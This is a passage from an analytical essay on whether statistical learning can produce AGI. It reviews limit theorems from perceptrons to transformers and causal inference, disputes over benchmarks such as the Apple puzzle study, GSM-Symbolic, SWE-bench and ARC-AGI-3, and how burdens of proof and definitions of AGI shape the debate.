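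Smith's description of the obstacle leaves some room for overcoming it. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) quotes him as saying that this would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus, and that "We are not holding our breath." His forecast about mathematicians is reasonable, but they once lacked the calculus too.

As Simon grants, some questions about complex systems are provably beyond any computer, however powerful. It is less clear that an intelligent machine would have to answer them. No known formula gives the exact paths of several bodies pulling on one another in space, for instance, but NASA still hit an asteroid 160 metres across, seven million miles away, and changed its course. Approximation was enough for that purpose but may not be for others, so the argument has to be made task by task.

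Part of the October 2026 paper criticises the tests on which language models score well. Landgrebe and Smith write that flaws in these tests weaken the evidence that AGI is near but are not evidence that AGI is impossible. They call their own claim "modal and universal", meaning that it is about what is possible and covers every machine anyone will ever build, whereas a flawed test is a failure of one particular instrument.

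They predict that better tests, whose material is constantly renewed and kept out of training, will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Read literally, that is already false, because most long messages people type to a chatbot are new, and the chatbot often answers them sensibly. They presumably mean new kinds of situation, which would be a fairer test but harder to define.

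## Limit theorems for particular models and what later systems did

Landgrebe and Smith make a claim about every possible machine but have no mathematical proof. Other critics have had sound proofs that cover only one kind of model. People have drawn much wider conclusions from theorems about simple neural networks, transformers and learning from observation, and those conclusions can now be checked against later systems.

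### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

A perceptron is a simple neural network that decides by weighted vote. The AI researchers Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, give the example of a seesaw with seven evenly spaced places for pebbles. A pebble counts −3 at the left end, 0 in the middle and +3 at the right end, and the seesaw tips to the right if the total is above zero. In general, a perceptron checks some simple features of its input, φ₁ to φₙ, each of which is 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if

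*w*₁φ₁ + … + *w*ₙφₙ > θ

Learning changes the weights *w* and the threshold θ, but the features stay fixed. If suitable weights exist, a simple procedure is certain to find them eventually. (Minsky and Papert remark that trying every possible setting would eventually find them too, so what matters is the speed.)

For some tasks no suitable weights exist. Exclusive-or takes two inputs and answers "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. If the features are just the two inputs, a perceptron that computes exclusive-or must satisfy four conditions:

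- Inputs 0 and 0, answer "no": 0 ≤ θ
- Inputs 1 and 0, answer "yes": *w*₁ > θ
- Inputs 0 and 1, answer "yes": *w*₂ > θ
- Inputs 1 and 1, answer "no": *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can produce weights and a threshold that meet every condition.

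Minsky and Papert use the same reasoning to show that a perceptron cannot tell whether a drawing is all in one piece if each of its features depends only on a small patch of the drawing. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that altering either end makes it a single piece, but altering both leaves it in two. For the perceptron to answer correctly, either change alone must raise the vote above the threshold. No patch covers both ends, so making both changes raises the vote even further, and the perceptron wrongly answers that the figure is in one piece. Features that covered more of the drawing could avoid this, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points some of them would have to depend on many hundreds of points each.

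These proofs assume fixed features and a single layer of adjustable weights. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert had only a conjecture. They called it an important problem to "elucidate (or reject) our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" (quoted on Quotewise, a quotation site), and added that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology", which seems harsh, since they labelled their opinion as intuition and invited others to test it.

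Many readers did not separate the opinion from the theorems. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalled that people took the book as proof that neural networks were dead as models of the mind, when it had shown "something much less than this". He pointed out that more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons *can* do.

### How backpropagation changed matters

Minsky and Papert already knew that an extra layer would make exclusive-or possible. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) shows a network that computes exclusive-or with one hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

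| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | off | 0 | no |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | off | 1 | yes |
| 1 and 1 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

In 1969, researchers lacked a good way for a network to learn such weights. The training data contain the right answer for the output unit but not for a hidden unit, so it was unclear how to correct the weights leading into the hidden unit.

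Backpropagation, the method that Rumelhart and colleagues describe, calculates a correction for every unit. It needs each unit to respond smoothly, because with a hard threshold a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect at all. The network first computes its answer. Then, for an output unit that gave *o* when the target was *t*, the error signal is

δ = (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*)

For a hidden unit with output *h*, connected to that output unit by weight *w*, it is

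δ_hidden = *h*(1 − *h*) × *w* × δ

If the hidden unit feeds several others, the method adds up their contributions. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads into times the output of the unit it comes from.

Suppose both inputs are 1, so the target is 0, but the network gives 0.7. The output unit's signal is −0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or −0.147, so its total should come down. If the hidden unit's output is 0.6 and its weight to the output unit is −2, its signal is 0.6 × 0.4 × (−2) × (−0.147), or about +0.07. The hidden unit should become more active because it holds the output down. According to Rumelhart and colleagues, working backwards this way takes about as much computation as producing the answer, so it is practical for networks with many layers.

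Backpropagation lacks the perceptron's guarantee of finding a solution when one exists. A network with hidden units can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this seldom mattered in their simulations. Engineers used the method even though no one had found the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought someone might find.

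Papert was unimpressed that one of the new networks had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or, and he complained that all the evidence came from toy problems. He also warned that neural networks "scale very badly". He described the disagreement as one about the burden of proof. Enthusiasts, he said, assumed that a new kind of network was "innocent until proven guilty" of the perceptron's faults, whereas a rigorous researcher would treat the faults as possible until somebody had ruled them out.

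Papert's demand for theoretical analysis was reasonable in 1988. The theorems about perceptrons gave people a reason to look for similar faults in the new networks, and nobody had shown that large networks would work. But the theorems were weak evidence that large networks would fail, and his warning about scale turned out to be wrong. Backpropagation trained the network that learned to label ImageNet photographs in 2012, and it trains today's language models. Researchers learned that large networks could work by building them, rather than through the analysis Papert had asked for.

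### Transformers that answer in one pass

Most large language models are transformers, networks that process all the words of their input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) studies what a transformer can compute if it has to answer immediately after reading its input.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a one-pass transformer can compute only what shallow circuits of threshold gates can. A threshold gate takes any number of 0s and 1s and checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of them are 1s. The circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than a fixed power of its length.

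An imaginary office has as many clerks as it needs, but only ten rounds of work to answer a question. In each round, every clerk can count the results of all the others. The office can quickly find out whether most of a million ballots favour one candidate. It will struggle with a task in which each step depends on the previous one, because it can do at most ten steps in sequence.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups around. If a widely held conjecture about circuits is right, no circuit of fixed depth can track the ball through every series of swaps, however long, so no one-pass transformer can either. Under similar conjectures, a one-pass transformer cannot solve every set of linear equations exactly.

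The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, with the number of digits growing only as the logarithm of the input's length. This is enough to identify the position of any word in the input, but not to encode the whole input in one number. The limits also concern long inputs, so a given transformer might still track the cups perfectly for fifty swaps.

Merrill and Sabharwal then suggested, calling it speculation, that any model that computes in parallel to the same degree will have similar limits. Parallel computation makes it practical to train very large models, so they saw a "potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm". But they noted that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

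### Writing out the steps

Each word a chatbot produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds to what transformers can compute.

In the cup example, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so a thousand swaps take about a thousand steps. Each step requires only the last position and the next swap, which a fixed number of layers can look up.

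The same idea works for any Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one step for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read a square of the tape, the transformer looks up what the machine last wrote there.

The results depend on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, *n*:

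| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what threshold circuits of fixed depth can |
| About log *n* | Perhaps slightly more, but not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the position of the ball |
| About *n*² | Also whether a route exists through the one-way streets |
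| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A method that runs in polynomial time is what van Rooij and colleagues call tractable. So if a computer can solve a yes-or-no problem by a tractable method, some transformer can solve it by writing out enough steps. (The failure with one-way streets again depends on an unproved conjecture.)

Like the universal approximation theorem, this result does not show that training will find the right parameters, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. Their positive results also assume a slightly idealised design.

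The 2022 theorem still applies to each pass through a transformer. Written reasoning gets around it by using many passes, which must run one after another. For an input of 10,000 words, *n*² is 100 million steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps will often be impractical. Part of their trade-off therefore remains, because a model that needs long chains of reasoning gives up some of the speed of parallel work.

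The theory was also useful to people who wanted better models. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal cited experiments in which GPT-4 failed at reasoning problems based on the theory. Developers have since trained models to write out much more of their reasoning before they answer, and the one-pass theorem does not apply to these models.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl based his criticism on the data that systems learn from. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) divides questions into three levels. Questions about association concern what seeing *X* tells us about *Y*. Questions about intervention concern what will happen to *Y* if someone sets *X*. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened to *Y* if *X* had been different. Pearl argues that answering a question requires information from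 its own level or a higher one. One therefore cannot answer questions about interventions from passive observation, "regardless of how big the data".

Two machines, each with two lights, *X* and *Y*, show why. In one, a coin toss decides whether *X* is on, and *Y* copies *X*. In the other, the coin toss decides whether *Y* is on, and *X* copies *Y*.

| | *Y* copies *X* | *X* copies *Y* |
|---|---|---|
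| What an observer records | Both on half the time, both off half the time | The same |
| Chance that *Y* is on when *X* is seen to be on | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that *Y* is on when someone forces *X* on | 1 | ½ |

Any method that has only the observer's records must give the same answer for both machines, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. A million more tosses or a faster computer would not help. Unlike the results about what transformers cannot do, this one does not depend on a conjecture and applies to short inputs as well as long ones.

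Pearl drew a very broad conclusion from it. He wrote that machine learning systems "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI", meaning AI with human-level intelligence, because they worked almost entirely with associations. He thought they would need a model of causes, like the ones he and others had developed.

Such a model can make observations much more useful. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80 per cent of them but to only 20 per cent of the mild cases. Among severe cases, 50 per cent recover with the drug and 30 per cent without it. Among mild cases, the figures are 90 and 70 per cent. Overall, 58 per cent of the treated patients recover and 62 per cent of the untreated, so the drug looks harmful. But if severity is the only thing that affects both treatment and recovery, the right calculation is

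P(recovery | do(drug)) = ½ × 50% + ½ × 90% = 70%

and without the drug it is ½ × 30% + ½ × 70%, or 50 per cent. The drug helps. As Pearl points out, the records cannot confirm the assumption about severity, which has to come from somewhere else.

### Reports of experiments and agents that act

A language model can get information about interventions from text. Suppose the records of the two lights include a note saying that someone forced *X* on ten times and that *Y* came on every time. That result was certain if *Y* copies *X*, but had only a 1 in 1,024 chance if *X* copies *Y*. A system that reads the note has only observed text, but the text reports an intervention. Every published drug trial in a model's training data also reports an intervention, so by Pearl's rule the model has information from the level required.

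A model still has to use the information in its training text well. It might repeat that aspirin relieves headaches without being able to work out the effect of something nobody has tried. Pearl said that no learning machine of 2018 could answer, for example, what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. A good test would therefore use situations that no text describes, such as a newly invented machine with hidden connections.

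A system can also carry out interventions itself. A reinforcement learning agent that could switch *X* on would soon find out which way the copying goes. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Pearl accepts that this kind of learning is possible, writing that children learn the effects of their actions through play and that AI planning systems learn from the actions available to them. His theorem is about passive observation, but statistical learning also includes learning from feedback on one's own actions.

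Experiments do not answer every counterfactual question. Suppose that in a large drug trial, half the treated patients recover and so do half the untreated patients. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial would give the same result either way. If Joe took the drug and recovered, he would have recovered without it in the first case but not the second. Nobody can rerun the trial on the same patients without the drug, so a scientist needs to know more about how the drug works, as a machine would.

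### What the cases share and a limit that has lasted

None of these theorems turned out to be false, but people wrongly treated a restriction on one way of building or training a model as if it applied to all learning. The researchers themselves had mentioned that hidden units, models that read their own output, and learning by acting fell outside the restrictions. Their theorems helped show which assumption to drop. The Ingenia theorem is different because it allows any learning method, and its weakness lies in the data that the method must handle.

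These three examples were easy to choose with hindsight, so they cannot show how often people get around a limit theorem. Brcic and Yampolskiy list a proved result about fairness with a more lasting consequence. Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. The bank wants its warnings to be equally reliable for both groups, so that 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group would default. It also wants to catch 80 per cent of the defaulters in each group.

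The bank has to flag 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 would default and 10 would repay. In the second group, it has to flag 20, of whom 16 would default and 4 would repay. It wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers in the first group, or 20 per cent, but only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5 per cent. If the bank makes these rates equal, one of the other two measures will no longer be equal across the groups.

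A better learning method cannot remove this conflict unless its predictions are perfect, because the proof depends only on the numbers of right and wrong predictions, not on how the bank makes them. Designers still have to choose which kind of equality matters most. But the proof also applies to human loan officers, so it gives no reason to think that a machine could not do their job.

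## What failed and passed tests prove

Most people who argue about AGI cite test results rather than theorems. Critics point to easy problems that a model gets wrong, and optimists point to hard ones that it gets right. But a model can fail because it lacks an ability, because the testers did not bring it out, or because the test was faulty. It can also pass without the ability if it has seen the answers or found a shortcut.

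### Performance and competence

Psychologists who study babies have a similar problem. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated in the air than at objects resting on a surface. They apparently knew something about gravity that their clumsiness had hidden.

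Firestone borrows two terms from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim", so her mistake is only a failure of performance. If she can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, she lacks competence in the language.

A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the rules for combining them, a failure that is harder to attribute to his vocal tract.

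Firestone wants researchers to compare people and machines fairly. They can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Many image classifiers, for example, have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so a fair comparison might give people the same list. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a related bias called "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A chatbot's mistakes in long multiplication, for instance, should be compared with the mistakes people make when they work without paper.

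### Looking for a better prompt

How well a language model does a task depends heavily on how it is prompted. Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3 users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," where sampling means having the model generate answers. When GPT-3 failed at a task, he could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked, and he concluded that the failure had been his. Researchers now call this work elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and training to draw out what a model can do.

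Gwern was right about a single failed prompt, but many failed prompts count as evidence, like any other failed search. A success can also mislead. If a model guesses at random on a question with four possible answers, someone who tries ten prompts has a 94 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once. To show that a prompt draws out real knowledge, they have to try it on new questions.

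The computer scientist Ernest Davis tested a prompt that let GPT-3 answer "Yo be real" to nonsense questions. He added three examples to help it and allowed it to say "I don't know". GPT-3 then sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and said it didn't know the answers to many easy ones. The prompt had fixed one failure partly by creating others, which testing only nonsense questions would not have shown.

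### The Apple puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which many people took as proof of a missing ability. The researchers tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of thought before answering. They used puzzles because they could make each one harder without changing its rules and could check every move with a program.

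| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*N* − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too | Depends on *N* and the size of the boat |
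| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks into given stacks | Grows in proportion to *N* |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and most of them got 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds solved almost none of the hard puzzles. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less, although they were well below their limit on output length.

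Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but models began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the solution method for two of the puzzles, so the models only had to follow the steps, but they still failed at about the same point.

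Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs* treated the results as further proof that even the latest reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond what they were trained on. Landgrebe and Smith cite the study to support their view that machines will never handle sequences absent from their training. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, was less impressed. He saw the study as a more thorough version of the trick questions people had long used to catch language models out.

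### Answers too long to write

Some of the failures came from the test. The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi grows very fast, and it is easy to see why. Let *M*(*N*) be the smallest number of moves for *N* disks. The largest disk can't reach the target peg until all the others are on the spare peg, which takes at least *M*(*N* − 1) moves. The largest disk then needs a move of its own, and the others need another *M*(*N* − 1) to get back on top of it. So

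*M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1

One disk takes one move, so the numbers run 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, always one less than a power of two. Fifteen disks take 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, moves.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens to write. A full answer for 15 disks would then need some 330,000 tokens, while Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. (He had money for only a few trials.)

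Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped towers of more than 12 disks. But eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the token limit cannot explain why models failed there. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut their answers short by choice. That doesn't fit the errors very well. With eight disks, models typically went wrong at around the fortieth move, and a model that was only shortening its answer would have stopped instead of making a mistake.

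Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, giving it the new position, and asking again. It still struggled at around eight disks. More elaborate elicitation evidently does not always help, since two copies of the model working together did worse, running into trouble at four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth.

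Another possibility is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of completing 255 moves without an error, a 36 per cent chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks, and practically no chance of completing 32,767. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a model of compounding errors to explain why puzzles with long solutions are hard to learn. But a constant error rate would put the first error at about the same move whatever the number of disks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with 12.

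Models normally choose each token partly at random, so Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether this randomness caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles with some randomness and none when it always chose the most probable token.

The Tower of Hanoi results therefore show that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure in writing, even when given the procedure. They don't show that the models lacked the idea behind it. Lawsen's programs don't show that the models had worked out the idea themselves, either, because the method is in many textbooks and a model could have copied it.

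Shojaee and colleagues do not let models run programs, and they compare this to an exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. This restriction makes sense for studying unaided reasoning, but the dispute about AGI concerns what a system can do, and people use paper and computers too. If a trained model writes and runs a correct program for a puzzle, it has solved the puzzle.

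### Crossings that nobody could make

River Crossing had a worse fault, because some of its puzzles were impossible to solve. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all puzzles with four or more pairs, but there is no solution with that boat for six or more pairs. Lawsen pointed out that a model would have scored zero for correctly saying that those puzzles had no solution.

Shojaee and colleagues answered by keeping only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They added that their main finding survived, since most models had already failed with three pairs. That is a fair defence of what they found about those models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and the same two-person boat, so not every reasoning model of the time failed.

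The number of moves in a puzzle's solution is a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that Gemini also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings but needs no planning beyond the first few, because one actor and agent can stay in the boat and take another pair across each time. Gemini had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solutions are much shorter but few sequences of moves work.

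### Old questions with new numbers

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers on the Apple puzzles, had already led GSM-Symbolic, a study based on GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems that may have been in the models' training data. GSM-Symbolic turned 100 of these problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. For example, a baker who fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each might become a gardener who fills 17 trays with 23 seedlings each. A pupil who understood the first problem should be able to solve the second. The 25 models tested did consistently worse on the new versions, and the researchers inferred that the models did not really reason.

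Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. After accounting for some problems being harder than others in all their versions, they found that the change for 12 of the 20 models was no larger than chance would plausibly produce.

They also found that the design was flawed because the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although the GSM-Symbolic researchers had said the range was not significantly greater. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that each extra digit counted for about one. Once they allowed for number size, the change was no longer significant for four of the remaining eight models.

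These eight models failed for different reasons. One small model, phi-2, handled the new versions when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. Another, gemma-2b, handled them when the example solutions first listed the known quantities and the goal. For two others, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models had learned the patterns of the original questions.

Their result also has a weakness, because a change that is not statistically significant may still be real. If a model gets 80 of the 100 original problems right, the margin of error on that score is about eight points either way. Comparing each problem with its own variants helps, but it could still miss a drop of two or three points. The 25 falling scores are not 25 independent pieces of evidence for the original claim, since every model took the same test with the same larger numbers. All 20 models in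 the later study had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the leading models of 2026.

### How a machine got the right answer

A machine could also pass a test of intelligence without being intelligent. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that might sound as clever as its builders but only looks up its replies. The builders have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever the other person types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way as theirs and gives the next line.

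Nobody could build this machine. If a judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the list would have to cover 10⁹⁰ possibilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block argued that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence, because it also matters how the machine produces them. But something like his list is practical for a short public test.

Roitblat draws on Block when he criticises people who infer general intelligence from test scores. They reason that a generally intelligent system would pass, so a system that passed must be generally intelligent. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The conclusion does not follow, just as you cannot infer from an empty cookie jar who ate the cookies.

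Roitblat imagines how a score on the original version of ARC-AGI could mislead. In this test, someone sees a few coloured grids change and has to work out the rule. A company could generate a huge number of grids, pay people to label the rule in each, and train a model on the labels. The model would pass even though the people had done the reasoning. Roitblat's point is that the score could not rule this out, and he doesn't claim that any company did it.

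An invalid argument can still provide good evidence. Crumbs on a child's jumper do not prove that she took the cookies, but they make it more likely. Similarly, passing a test is stronger evidence of an ability when a system without that ability would be less likely to pass. If a reasoning system would pass 90 per cent of the time and a system with memorised answers 85 per cent, a pass is little evidence of reasoning. If fresh questions reduce the memorising system's pass rate to 5 per cent, a pass multiplies the odds of reasoning over memorising by 18.

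So Roitblat is right to ask about the method, because it affects which tasks the system will be able to do next. A pupil who has learned the answer key, for example, will fail when the questions change. But if AGI means being able to do the tasks people can do, a strange method doesn't in itself count against a system.

### Tests that leak

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers get into a model's training data, which is hard to rule out for anything on the internet. Landgrebe and Smith describe one way to detect it. Researchers took multiple-choice questions, hid one of the wrong answers and asked models to fill it in. A model can't work out by reasoning which wrong answer the examiner wrote, but some commercial models guessed it. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method that is reliable in every setting.

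One possible remedy is to combine many tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compares benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) to the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality. A single question may be badly worded, but such faults can cancel out over many questions. He warns that existing ways of extracting an ability from many scores often measure the size of the model instead. Averaging also won't help if a model has read most of the tests, because contamination nearly always pushes scores upwards.

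### Two tests of programming

SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, rejected some correct solutions and accepted some incorrect ones. It asks models to fix real faults in public software projects and checks their work with the projects' own tests. Human reviewers screened out bad problems to produce a 500-problem subset called SWE-bench Verified. Developers then quoted their scores on this subset whenever they released a model, and the best scores reached about 80 per cent.

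In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the whole set. The flaws included tests that rejected correct solutions. If all 82 problems had such tests, a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, so some passes may have come from the training data.

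Its successor, SWE-bench Pro, has longer problems and includes software that is not public. Leading models scored roughly 23 per cent when it came out, compared with over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith see this gap as a sign that models cannot cope with what is new to them, though they grant that part of it comes from harder problems. OpenAI reports that the best score has since risen to 80.3 per cent, so the initial score measured what models could do at the time but was a poor guide to how later ones would perform.

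The new score also needs careful interpretation, because OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro is broken. Solving every sound problem would give a model only about 70 per cent. If both the score and the estimate are right, the model must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. Some of their tests may be too lenient. Others may accept only one particular solution, which the model could have found by luck or memorised.

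### From half a per cent to 99.9

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could solve every game, but the best model scored 0.50 per cent.

In March, the games were easy for people and almost impossible for models, which was about as strong a result as someone arguing for a barrier could want. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. Both systems, like the one tested in March, came from statistical learning. The March score was good evidence about the models of that time, but anyone who had treated it as a limit on the whole approach would have been wrong within six months.

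The 62.7 per cent came from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from elicitation. If ARC Prize had published only the lower figure, people would have mistaken what was mostly a memory problem for a large missing ability.

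The standard harness is still better for comparing companies, because it is the same for every model. The higher score shows more of what Astra can do with suitable help. Roitblat would want to know how much of that score is due to OpenAI's engineers. That depends on whether the memory features are useful in general or only for games like these. Someone could test this by using the same set-up for a very different kind of task.

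Nobody can explain Astra's score as a memorised answer key if the scored games stayed secret, as ARC Prize intends. But companies could still have trained their models on the published games and on imitations of them. This would be more like practice than cheating, and people practise too. It does mean that part of the rise since March may reflect skill at this style of game, and would not carry over to a new test. (Whether such a score amounts to AGI is a question of definition.)

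### Who has to rule out what

People must support what they assert, so anyone who infers an ability from a passed test has to rule out contamination and shortcuts, and anyone who infers a missing ability from a failed test has to rule out weak elicitation and a faulty test. Reporting only that a model failed 25 times with a given prompt requires much less proof than concluding that it cannot reason.

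Unequal access to evidence complicates the rule. Like a taxpayer, the company holds the relevant records, in this case of its training data, so it should do most of the checking for contamination. Critics are also at a disadvantage in eliciting a model's abilities, because the company knows the model best and may have tools that outsiders lack, so it would be unfair to make critics try every possible prompt. A critic who has tried several sensible prompts, and checked that people can solve the problems, has done enough to expect an answer. The company can answer that the prompts were bad only if it produces one that works on new problems.

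A test could satisfy both sides if they agreed on it beforehand. Suppose an independent examiner invents a new kind of puzzle and writes 250 examples. A program confirms that each has a solution, and a group of people attempt them with pencil and paper. The examiner gives the company 50 examples to practise on and two weeks to find the best prompts and tools. The company must then freeze its set-up and run it once on the 200 examples it has never seen.

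The practice examples address the complaint about weak elicitation, and the hidden examples address the complaint about memorised answers. Because the set-up is frozen, nobody can try ten prompts on a puzzle and report only the one that worked. The examiner should also run a standard set-up, as ARC Prize did, and accept a working program as well as a written list of moves. With 200 puzzles, a score of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

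If a model failed this test and people passed, the model's defenders would have few excuses left. But the result would apply only to that model, and the next one might pass. If the model passed, critics could no longer say that it had seen the answers, though they could ask for a different kind of puzzle.

This design suits puzzles that take an hour. Many of the abilities still in dispute involve jobs that last months, and 200 six-month jobs would take people a hundred years of work. Examiners will have to rely on a few long trials, where luck, prompting and the choice of job can all greatly affect the result.

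## How the wording of the claim decides who must prove what

Even a long and fair trial cannot show whether a system is AGI if the two sides mean different things by the term. The claim that statistical learning can produce AGI has the form

∃*s* ∈ *S* ∀*t* ∈ *T*: *s* can do *t*

where *S* contains every system that counts as a product of statistical learning and *T* contains every task that an AGI has to do. A longer list of tasks makes the claim harder to prove and easier to deny. A broader idea of statistical learning has the opposite effect, because it gives the optimist more systems to choose from and the sceptic more to rule out. Either side can therefore lighten its own burden by redefining a word, without any new evidence.

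### What counts as AGI

In a 2026 *Nature* comment, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models are already AGI. According to Erika Johnson's description of the essay for the university, they look for breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each field). They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, because no individual person has either. They also don't require much physical ability, since Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

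They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert level includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They think that leading models have reached the expert level and that few people ever get beyond it.

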